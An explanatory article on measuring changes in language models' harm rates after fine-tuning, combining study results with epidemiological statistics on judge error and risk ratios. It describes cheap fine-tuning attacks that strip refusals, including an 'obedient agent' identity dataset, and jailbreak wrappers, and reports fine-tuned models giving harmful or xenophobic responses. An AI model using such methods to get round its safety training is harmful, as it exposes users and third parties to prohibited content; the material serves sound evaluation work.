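# Measuring and reporting changes in harm rates after fine-tuning

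## How a change in harm rate is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. For example, a hospital might use consultation records, and a software firm might use its own code. The developer supplies instructions and the answers the model should give, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable by lowering the sum of −log p(answer | instruction) over all the examples.

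The *starting model* is the model that enters the fine-tuning under study. It has already gone through two stages of training. In pre-training, it learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which does not by itself make a model helpful or harmless. In post-training, developers taught it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, partly by showing it sample answers (instruction tuning) and partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

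If the new training examples include no harmful requests, nothing in the sum above penalises a change in how the model treats such requests. A chatbot trained on school arithmetic often stops refusing to write malware. Its developer could reasonably expect it to keep refusing, since the lack of a penalty doesn't make a change inevitable.

### The 2023 experiment

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4, given the company's policy, the instruction and a scoring guide, then scored each response from 1 (the model declined)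 to 5 (it did what the user asked without any deviation). The "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that scored 5. It excludes responses that scored 4, even though these include explicitly prohibited content by the guide's definition.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
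| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The top row describes a cheap attack. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The second row also describes an attack, but its training examples contain nothing toxic and only teach the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. The results in the lower two rows worried people who had no intention of attacking anything, because Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, of the kind a well-meaning developer would use.

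The same GPT-3.5 Turbo model has four different starting rates in the table because the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's message, differed from dataset to dataset. Qi and colleagues kept the prompt the same before and after each fine-tuning, so the comparison within a row is fair.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. For the Alpaca version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues also scored the responses with a keyword list, counting a response as harmful if it lacked phrases like "I'm sorry". The harm rate rose from 11.2% to 44.6% by that measure, but only from 0% to 1.8% with OpenAI's moderation tool, which was built mainly to catch toxic or explicit language. GPT-4 was the most credible of the three judges, and Qi and colleagues checked it against their own labels on 400 responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum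 of 1, was 0.54 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, with a cutoff of 3. The published rates use a cutoff of 5, so the 0.79 applies to a slightly different measurement.

### How general the effect is

Newer models also show the effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models and reports a substantial increase in harmfulness. In a case closer to deployment, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a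 public set of harmful requests, but only from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, another set.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. Their judge rated 66.0% of responses unsafe after training on maths problems, 46.4% after Python code, and only 6.2% after classifying film reviews as favourable or not.

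Sometimes the harm rate is no higher after fine-tuning than before. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on four small models trained for five passes through tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first passes and fell later. By the end, two of the models were about where they had started and one had improved. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini also became less harmful when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. This is probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

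Two studies reached opposite results about UltraMedical, a family of medical fine-tunes. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares an UltraMedical model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds that unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 61.2%, while a different medical fine-tune reached only 4.8%. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical is the family that consistently became safer, while several others got worse. The two studies used different tests, so both may be right about what they measured, but a reader who saw only one would form a firm opinion of the family that the other contradicts.

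Researchers still debate why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more harmful, but the change can be measured without settling that question. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In an experiment by Fraser and colleagues, a Llama model trained on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions ended up far less harmful than one trained on the human-written answers, which suggests that the new content of the data is the main cause. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests but that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising and refusing them. As evidence, they note that a fixed refusal-style opening can halve the rate of unsafe responses without retraining.

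### From prompts to a reported change

The measurement starts with a set of prompts, mostly requests that a safe model should refuse. Fraser and colleagues used the 440 in SORRY-Bench, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled 1,840 from several benchmarks. The *harm rate* is the share of responses to a stated set of prompts that are harmful by a stated definition. Since these prompts are meant to provoke bad behaviour, a harm rate of 4% on them doesn't mean that 4% of ordinary conversations produce harmful responses.

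Next, the starting model and the fine-tuned model each answer every prompt under the same settings. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, but at higher values it can give different answers to the same prompt. Qi and colleagues used 0, and Fraser and colleagues used both 0 and 0.7.

The next step is to decide which responses are harmful. People could read them all, but studies often produce many thousands, so most use a *judge*, an automated classifier or language model that labels each response as harmful or not. Some judges are general-purpose models given written instructions, such as GPT-4, which was used this way in 2023. Others are built for the task, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Alssum and colleagues used. From here on, a "positive" is a response that the judge labeled harmful.

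What comes out is the *flagged rate*:

flagged rate = (number of responses the judge calls harmful) / (number of responses)

Guo and colleagues define their main measure this way and call it the attack success rate, a common name in this literature even when no attack is involved. The flagged rate equals the harm rate only if the judge makes no errors or its errors cancel out. Finally, the study reports the change between the two models, either by subtracting one rate from the other (the *risk difference*, in percentage points) or by dividing the later rate by the earlier one (the *risk ratio*).

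In an invented example, a developer gives a model 400 prompts before and after fine-tuning. The true harm rates are 1% and 4%, so 4 responses are harmful before and 16 after. A decent but imperfect judge flags an average of about 19 responses before and 29 after. The developer, who sees only the flags, reports a rise from 4.8% to 7.2%.

### What the judge gets right and wrong

The fine-tuned model's 400 responses are grouped below by their true label and by the judge's label, to show where those flags come from. The counts are averages over many repetitions, so they include decimals.

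| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 13.6 (true positives) | 15.4 (false positives) | 29.0 |
| Judge passes it | 2.4 (false negatives) | 368.6 (true negatives) | 371.0 |
| Total | 16 | 384 | 400 |

Medical researchers use the same layout to test a diagnosis against a gold standard, the best available evidence of who is ill. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) applies it to algorithms that identify diseases from insurance records. The standard measures are all calculated from the four inner cells.

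*Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge flags a harmful response, here 13.6/16, or 0.85. *Specificity* is the probability that it passes a harmless one, here 368.6/384, or 0.96. The *false-positive rate* is one minus the specificity, or 0.04. Because this rate applies to 384 harmless responses, the judge produces 15.4 false alarms, more than the 13.6 harmful responses it correctly flags.

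*Positive predictive value*, also known as precision, runs in the other direction. It is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, 13.6/29.0, or about 47%. Unlike the previous two it depends on how common harm is, as Bayes' theorem makes plain:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × harm rate) / (sensitivity × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate))

For the starting model, which has a harm rate of 1%, the share of the judge's flags that are correct drops to about 18%, even though the judge is just as good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

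*Youden's J* summarizes a judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96, J is 0.85 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.81. This is the difference between the judge's chance of flagging a harmful response (0.85) and its chance of flagging a harmless one (0.04). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one that flags both kinds of response equally often.

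In practice nobody has the true labels for all 400 responses, so researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation set*, a smaller collection of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. Even there, the "true" labels are the judgements of careful people, who can disagree. When four of the researchers who ran the 2023 experiment labelled the same 100 responses, their agreement beyond chance was 0.61, and 0.71 after they met to discuss the worst disagreements.

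### Fine-tuning as an exposure

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this kind of problem. In a cohort study, they follow people with and without some exposure, such as a new drug, and compare how often each group develops a disease. When they work from insurance records, they can't examine the patients, so they use an algorithm to infer from diagnoses and prescriptions who had, for instance, a heart attack. The algorithm misses some cases and falsely identifies others.

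The fine-tuning study has the same structure. Fine-tuning is the exposure, the starting model supplies the unexposed group, a harmful response is the outcome, and the judge is the imperfect diagnostic test. Much of the vocabulary also applies. The judge's errors are *nondifferential misclassification* if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, and *differential* otherwise. Ii and colleagues assume nondifferential misclassification in their calculations and add that a real study has to justify this assumption.

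The analogy with drug studies is imperfect, mostly in ways that help AI researchers. A patient either took the drug or didn't, and those who took it may have been sicker to begin with. The original and fine-tuned models can answer the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain a change in the harm rate. Researchers can also easily sample responses again to see how often a harmful one occurs, whereas they can't rerun a patient's heart attack. Fraser and colleagues gave the same models the same prompts five times. A fine-tuned Llama model answered one request for abuse aimed at Asian students with a rebuke on one occasion and xenophobic insults on another.

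A test of fine-tuning has the disadvantage that all 400 responses come from one model, fine-tuned once, whereas 400 patients in a drug trial each respond to the drug separately.

Four things can distort a reported change in harm rate. The judge makes errors, which made the hypothetical rise from 1% to 4% appear as a rise from 4.8% to 7.2%. With only a few hundred prompts, chance can shift both rates. Where harm is rare, a rate can depend on a few responses; Llama-2's starting rate of 0.3% came from one response out of 330. Finally, retraining on the same data with a different random seed can produce a model with a different harm rate.

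## Deciding what to measure and how to express the change

Researchers measuring the effect of fine-tuning on harm rates have to decide what counts as a harmful response, which prompts the rate describes, how many responses to generate per prompt, and whether to report the change as a difference or a ratio. They would face these decisions even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts. Each decision has several reasonable options, which can produce very different headline results for the same model. People who choose after seeing the results tend to find good reasons for the option that suits them, so it is best to write the choices down before generating any responses.

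### What counts as a harmful response

The easiest outcome to measure is non-refusal, using a keyword list like the one in the 2023 experiment. A keyword search gives the same result every time and doesn't need a language model as a judge, but it can overcount or undercount harmful responses. If a model answers a request for malware with a vague lecture on computer history, the search counts that as non-refusal. If the model apologises and then supplies the malware, the search counts that as a refusal.

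Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measured both non-refusal, judged by keywords, and harmfulness. They fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, reworded so that the model would at first tend to refuse them, and paired these with ordinary helpful answers. A judge model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) scored responses to harmful requests on the five-point scale from the 2023 experiment, where 1 is a clean refusal, and the scores were averaged. After training on 1,000 reworded examples, a model failed to refuse 94% of the AdvBench requests and had a mean score of 2.47. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples of summarising dialogues raised non-refusal slightly, to 96%, but lowered the mean score to 1.90. The extra data brought the mean score more than a third of the way back to 1, although the keyword measure showed no improvement in safety.

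A mean score doesn't show how the scores are distributed. A mean of 2 could come from a model that always scores 2, which the scoring guide reserves for warnings and general information, or from a model that scores 5 on a quarter of the requests and 1 on the rest, which is much worse. For this reason, and because a rate is easier to interpret, most studies choose a cut-off on the scale and count the responses at or above it.

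Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) count scores of 4 and 5 as unsafe in *DataShield*, a method for removing risky examples from fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues had counted only 5. A cut-off of 4 seems right for a study of harm because responses that score 4 contain prohibited content, while a cut-off of 5 measures something closer to complete obedience. A cut-off of 3 would also count responses that engage with the request without enough caution but are not glaringly inappropriate. If researchers publish the individual scores, readers can apply a different cut-off.

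The definition of harm can matter more than the difference between models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 prompts to two open-weight models 100 times each and had a judge sort the responses into types. The same comparison would work for one model before and after fine-tuning.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
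|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often hedged or changed the subject without refusing, which the second definition counts against it. GPT-OSS rarely did, but 6.1% of its responses were gibberish. Fine-tuning can damage a model's fluency as well as its safety, so a study needs a rule for incoherent responses. A keyword search would count most of them as non-refusals, which makes a broken model look dangerous. Reporting incoherent responses separately is clearer.

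### Partial compliance and disagreement between judges

Responses that help a little are the hardest to classify. A model might decline to write a phishing email but describe what makes such emails convincing. Two competent judges can read this response correctly and still disagree about it because they define compliance differently.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in dozens of languages. Their main judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and they checked it by having other models judge 5,000 of the same responses, about half of them to harmful prompts. Agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 between the main judge and Llama Guard 4, and 0.46 between the main judge and Llama-3.3-70B. The main judge and Llama-3.3-70B agreed much more on whether a model had refused a harmless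 request, with a kappa of 0.90.

In almost all disagreements about responses to harmful prompts, the main judge flagged a response that Llama-3.3-70B passed. The main judge flagged 1,134 responses, and Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 523 of those. Of the 1,362 responses that the main judge passed, Llama-3.3-70B flagged 29. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that the main judge also flags partial compliance and information with both harmless and harmful uses, which the other judges accept.

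The main conclusions held when the judge was changed. Attack success fell from the original models to the fully trained ones for both model families, on both sets of prompts and with all three judges. By the main judge's scores, translated prompts also succeeded more often than English ones in three of four comparisons. All three gaps also appeared with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Two appeared with Llama Guard, and its estimate for the third was too noisy to show whether there was a gap. For changes below two percentage points by the main judge's scores, the judges did not consistently agree on the direction.

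Even when the judges' results matched in direction, they could differ considerably in size. For one model, Apertus-8B, the first stage of training lowered attack success on HarmBench by 6.8 points according to the main judge, 10.2 according to Llama Guard and 2.6 according to Llama-3.3-70B. A different definition of compliance could easily change the size of a three-point rise like the one in the invented example.

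The results changed much less when Wu and colleagues replaced the judge but kept the scoring guide and the cut-off. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-4o for two of their models, and none of the eight rates after ordinary fine-tuning moved by more than 1.7 points. This suggests that the written definition deserves at least as much attention as the choice of judge, although two judges can produce similar rates while disagreeing about individual responses.

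However harm is defined, a harm rate needs a companion measure on harmless requests, because a model can have a perfect safety score and still be useless. Wang and colleagues trained one model to give the same refusal to every instruction. It refused every AdvBench request, with a perfect mean score of 1.00, but it also refused all 200 ordinary instructions in a separate test.

### Which prompts the rate describes

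A harm rate and its change after fine-tuning both depend on the prompts used to measure them. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B before and after safety training on variants of the same 200 HarmBench requests. Attack success fell from 1.3% to 0.3% in English, and from 21.5% to 2.9% when averaged over 60 languages. Someone who tested only in English would have concluded that the model rarely complied with harmful requests even before the training, and that the training made little difference. The choice of benchmark can even determine whether the harm rate appears to rise or fall.

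The mix of topics matters too. Broadwater drew five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, so unfair market practices have the same weight in the average as child sexual abuse. That is a sensible way to cover a lot of ground, but no population of users divides its requests like this. The rate among users depends on what they ask:

harm rate in deployment = sum over request types of (share of requests × harm rate for that type)

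A benchmark estimates the harm rate for a few types of request, but not how common those types are in actual use. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to the developer's chatbot resembles the 400 test prompts, and that the other 999 never lead to harm. Among 100,000 requests, 100 would resemble the test prompts. The starting model, at a 1% harm rate, would give one harmful response to these on average, and the fine-tuned model, at 4%, would give four. Multiplying the 4% benchmark rate by all 100,000 requests would wrongly predict 4,000.

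Broadwater multiplies in this way and gets 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000 queries for Gemma. According to the paper, the estimates hold only for the conditions tested. They are useful for comparing models under heavy use of similar prompts, but not for predicting what the public will encounter.

A benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common safety benchmarks consist mostly of short, repetitive English prompts with no follow-up. Real users hold long conversations in many languages. The benchmark may also omit the most likely harm. A hospital's assistant will get few requests for malware but many questions about doses, so its developer needs to test it with prompts about doses.

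Somebody should also read the prompts to check their labels. Safety experts who checked the prompts used by Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the apparent over-caution was probably a reasonable response to doubtful requests.

### One response or several

Many studies take one response per prompt at temperature 0. This takes little compute and is nearly repeatable, but most chatbots run at higher temperatures, where a model whose most probable answer looks safe may still produce harmful ones fairly often. Testing at temperature 0 can also overstate failures. In Broadwater's experiment, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, counting gibberish, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of three other models barely changed. It is safest to test at the temperature users will get.

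Researchers who collect several responses per prompt can combine them in two ways. They can calculate the share of all responses that are harmful, or they can count a prompt as a failure if any of its k responses is harmful. The second method suits studies of determined attackers, who can keep trying until they succeed.

Counting harmful responses per attempt can give a very different number from counting the requests that succeed at least once. Neuwinger and colleagues placed each of 199 harmful requests inside ten different "jailbreak wrappers", standard texts meant to trick a model into complying. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful response in 17.0% of the attempts. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 17.1% with only the first wrapper and 51.8% with all ten. Without a wrapper, the same requests succeeded 19.6% of the time, so the wrappers had no clear effect on the chance of success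 per attempt. The rise to 51.8% came from having more attempts.

If attempts had succeeded independently, with a 17% chance on every request, ten attempts per request would have succeeded at least once on 84% of the requests. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because the model complied often with some requests and hardly ever with others. This is why no formula can reliably convert a per-response rate into an any-of-k rate.

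Any-of-k scoring also gives the judge k chances to make a mistake. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of k harmless responses is

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − specificity^k

If its errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.96 has a 4% chance of wrongly flagging a prompt with one harmless response, an 18% chance with five and a 34% chance with ten. For a model that never produces anything harmful on the 400 prompts, the judge would flag about 16 prompts with one response each and about 134 with ten each. With ten responses per prompt, a perfect judge would also report 34% for a model that had a 4% chance of harm on every attempt, so the score alone can't distinguish the harmless model from the harmful one.

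Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that mistakes a harmless chemistry answer for a recipe for explosives is likely to make the same mistake about the next nine answers to that prompt. If all ten responses were identical and the judge always decided the same way, the chance of a false flag would stay at 4%. So 34% is a high-end estimate, and the real figure depends on how much the responses and the errors vary.

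Beyer and colleagues recommend clearly separating single-attempt from many-attempt results, accounting for the judge's false-positive rate, and checking flagged responses by hand. Checking by hand is practical because people need to read only the flagged responses. It removes false alarms but does not find harmful responses that the judge missed.

The average is the better main result for measuring the effect of fine-tuning. Sampling more responses makes it more precise, and the false-positive rate stays at 4%. Where attackers are a concern, the report can also include an any-of-k rate, as long as both models get the same k, because extra attempts alone would make a model look worse.

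### Differences, ratios and odds

Suppose a developer has settled the outcome, the prompts and the number of responses, and the harm rate rises from 1% to 4%. The developer can truthfully call this a rise of 3 percentage points, a fourfold rise, or a 300% increase. The table compares this change with a rise from 40% to 43%.

| Harm rate before and after | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Relative increase | Odds ratio |
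|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 300% | 4.1 |
| 40% → 43% | 3 points | 1.08 | 7.5% | 1.13 |

The risk difference tells readers how many extra harmful responses to expect. In both rows, fine-tuning adds three for every 100 prompts, or about one for every 33. Someone deciding whether a more useful model is worth the extra harm, or how many moderators to hire, needs this number. But it doesn't show that the first model was very safe and became four times as likely to respond harmfully, while the second was already dangerous and its harm rate rose only slightly relative to where it started.

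The risk ratio shows this, and it is also likely to carry over better than the difference when the benchmark has a larger share of dangerous requests than ordinary use. In the chatbot with one dangerous request in 1,000, harmful responses rose from one to four per 100,000 requests. The ratio is still 4, but the difference is 0.003 percentage points instead of 3. The ratio stayed the same because the other requests never led to harm and the dangerous ones resembled the test prompts. It may change if either condition fails.

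Risk ratios can mislead when the starting rate is high or close to zero. A model that starts at 40% can't have a ratio above 2.5, even if all its responses become harmful, and the ratio is undefined for a model that starts at 0%. When the starting rate is tiny, one or two responses can change the ratio from 2 to 4. Judge errors can also distort the ratio badly. In the invented example, a developer who sees only the judge's flags would calculate a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4.

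The odds ratio is less intuitive. The odds of harm are the harm rate divided by one minus the harm rate, and the odds ratio compares the odds after fine-tuning with the odds before:

odds ratio = [rate after / (1 − rate after)] / [rate before / (1 − rate before)]

Statisticians like the odds ratio partly because counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones only inverts it. If the rate of harmful responses rises from 1% to 4%, the odds ratio is 4.1 for harmful responses and 1/4.1 for harmless ones. The risk ratio lacks this symmetry, since it is 4 for harmful responses but about 0.97 for harmless ones. Logistic regression, a common method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, also produces odds ratios.

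Readers mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio. This matters little when harm is rare, as in the first row of the table. But when Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, its harm rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, which is a risk ratio of about 49 and an odds ratio of about 430. Researchers who use logistic regression should convert the result back into rates before reporting it.

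Neither the difference nor the ratio is enough alone, and a percentage that could mean either is worse. A "3% increase" from 1% could mean a rise to 4% or to 1.03%. Wu and colleagues write in their paper's summary that their filtering method "reduces ASR [attack success rate] by 14.6%" compared with the best existing methods, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative fall. In their results, the average rate is 23.7% with the strongest rival filter and 15.1% with theirs, which is 8.6 points lower, or 36% in relative terms. Neither figure matches the summary. The 14.6% may come from a different set of comparisons, but a reader can't tell.

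Reporting raw counts prevents this confusion. A developer with perfect labels could write that harmful responses rose from 4 of 400 (1%) to 16 of 400 (4%), an increase of 3 percentage points and a risk ratio of 4. Readers who prefer another measure can calculate it from these counts. They can also avoid overinterpreting the fourfold increase, because they can see that the starting rate came from only four harmful responses.

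## How equal judge errors distort differences and ratios

The counts of 4 and 16 harmful responses in the invented example assumed perfect labels. Using a judge with the same sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.96) for both models, the developer would find a rise of 2.4 points instead of 3 and a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. The judge's errors therefore distort the ratio far more than the difference, even though the error rates are equal for both models. Real judges may be less consistent, since fine-tuning can change the kind of response they have to label.

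### From the harm rate to the flagged rate

Write θ for a model's harm rate, p for its flagged rate, and Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the response is harmful and the judge catches it, which has probability Se·θ, or the response is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake, which has probability (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). No response is both harmful and harmless, so the two probabilities add up:

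p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

For the two models in the example, this gives

starting model: 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 0.0085 + 0.0396 = 4.81%

fine-tuned model: 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0340 + 0.0384 = 7.24%

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, traces the study of equal errors to medical statistics, including papers by Bross (1954) and by Copeland and colleagues (1977). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same equation to language-model judges, but "positive" there means "judged correct". Fiedler's sensitivity is therefore the specificity of a judge that looks for failures, and vice versa.

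Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·θ = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

For a model that never does harm, the measured harm rate is 4%, the judge's false-positive rate. It then rises linearly, by J, or 0.81 percentage points, for every percentage point of true harm.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the line to set pass thresholds. If a developer requires a harm rate below 2%, the equivalent limit on the flagged rate is 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.02, or 5.6%. The starting model meets this limit and the fine-tuned model does not. Applying the 2% limit directly to the flagged rate would normally fail even a harmless model, whose expected flagged rate is 4%.

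The flagged rate is too high when harm is rare and too low when harm is common. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, work out where the two rates meet:

θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

For the invented judge this is 21%. In an example from Goldstein and colleagues, a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 measures a true rate of 10% as 16%, but measures a true rate of 25% correctly because the missed cases and false alarms are equal in number. Fiedler writes that the uncorrected rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Cases where the errors cancel out are an exception, but nobody could rely on them without already knowing the true rate.

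The line also provides a quick check on published results. If J is above zero, the average flagged rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 flagged one of Llama-2's 330 responses before fine-tuning. The invented judge, with its 4% false-positive rate, would have flagged about 13, so GPT-4's false-positive rate on those responses was almost certainly much lower.

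### The difference shrinks by a fixed proportion

Write θ₀ and θ₁ for the harm rates before and after fine-tuning, and p₀ and p₁ for the flagged rates. Subtracting one line from the other removes the false-positive rate:

p₁ − p₀ = J·(θ₁ − θ₀)

The true rise of 3 points becomes 0.81 × 3, or 2.43 points. It would also become 2.43 points if the harm rate had risen from 40% to 43%.

Equal judge error rates can change the difference between two models' harm rates because they apply to different mixtures of harmful and harmless responses. Crayton shows this with each model's net error, which is the false alarms minus the missed harms. The net error adds 3.81 points to the starting model's reported harm rate. It adds only 3.24 points to the fine-tuned model's rate, because that model produces more harmful responses for the judge to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. The reported difference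 is therefore 0.57 points too small.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, conclude that people who compare models should choose the judge with the highest J. In their example, two judges of safety violations are tested on 1,000 labelled responses. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, so its J is 0.61. Judge B misses more violations but raises fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 0.57, a specificity of 0.92 and a J of 0.49. B has the higher plain accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, but a true rise of 3 points in the violation rate would appear as 1.8 points with A and 1.5 with B.

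The measured difference can be close to the true one even when the outcome is crude. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (2022) reanalyses the records of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who studied childbed fever. Semmelweis used all deaths as a proxy for deaths from the fever, which gives perfect sensitivity but imperfect specificity. Mortality differed by 8.0 percentage points between two periods. If specificity was 0.91 in both, the lowest value the data allowed, the true difference was 8.0/0.91, or 8.8 points. The corrected difference changed markedly only when the reanalysis allowed the errors to differ between the periods.

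### Why false positives swamp the ratio

The false-positive rate does not cancel when one flagged rate is divided by the other:

flagged RR = p₁/p₀ = [(1 − Sp) + J·θ₁] / [(1 − Sp) + J·θ₀]

The same amount, 0.04, sits in the numerator and the denominator, and adding the same amount to both pulls any ratio towards 1. To see by how much, let L be Se/(1 − Sp), which epidemiologists call the positive likelihood ratio. The invented judge is 0.85/0.04, or 21.25, times as likely to flag a harmful response as a harmless one. Since J/(1 − Sp) equals L − 1, dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − Sp gives

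flagged RR = [1 + (L − 1)·θ₁] / [1 + (L − 1)·θ₀]

Now write RR for the true risk ratio and replace θ₁ with RR·θ₀. The numerator is then equal to RR·[1 + (L − 1)·θ₀] + (1 − RR), and dividing it by the denominator produces the formula that Ii and colleagues published for studies of medical databases:

flagged RR = RR + (1 − RR) / [θ₀·(Se/(1 − Sp) − 1) + 1]

Everything after the first RR is bias. In the example, the bias is −3/(0.01 × 20.25 + 1), or −2.49, so a true ratio of 4 becomes 1.51. The starting model's harm rate, θ₀, appears only in the denominator. If θ₀ is tiny, the denominator is close to 1 and the bias is close to 1 − RR, so the flagged ratio is close to 1 however large the true ratio is.

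Correct flags quadruple from 3.4 to 13.6, as they should, but the judge also raises about 15 or 16 false alarms each time. As a result, correct flags make up only 18% of all flags before fine-tuning and 47% after.

A rearrangement makes the damage easier to estimate:

flagged RR − 1 = (RR − 1) × J·θ₀/p₀

The last fraction is slightly smaller than the positive predictive value of the flags on the starting model (0.17 against 0.18 in the example). So if people read the starting model's flagged responses and find that about a fifth are harmful, the flagged ratio should show less than a fifth of the true excess over 1.

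The table applies the invented judge to models with different starting rates. The true ratios are 2 and 3, because a harm rate that starts at 30% can't quadruple.

| Starting harm rate | Starting flags that are real | Flagged rise if harm doubles | Flagged ratio when the true ratio is 2 | Flagged ratio when the true ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.08 points (true: 0.1) | 1.02 | 1.04 |
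| 1% | 18% | 0.81 points (true: 1) | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 70% | 8.1 points (true: 10) | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| 30% | 90% | 24.3 points (true: 30) | 1.86 | 2.72 |

In every row, the rise in the flagged rate is 81% of the rise in the true rate. The ratio is nearly right when the starting harm rate is 30%, but useless when it is 0.1%, because a tripling of harm would then look like a 4% relative increase.

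Raising specificity therefore improves the ratio more than raising sensitivity does. With perfect sensitivity and the same 4% false-positive rate, the flagged ratio in the running example would rise only from 1.51 to 1.58. With sensitivity still at 0.85, the ratio would be 2.4 at a specificity of 0.99 and 3.7 at 0.999.

Medical studies have the same problem. Ii and colleagues took the published error rates of three algorithms that find heart attacks in insurance records, and calculated how each would change a true ratio of 2 with a starting risk of 3%. The algorithm with a specificity of 0.998 would give a ratio of 1.93. The other two had specificities of about 0.93 and would give 1.24 and 1.26, even though one had a sensitivity of 0.81 and the other 0.89. According to CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a teaching page based on the 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues, when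 about 5% of the exposed group have the outcome, losing five points of specificity can leave an observed ratio of 1.2, which would be hard to detect.

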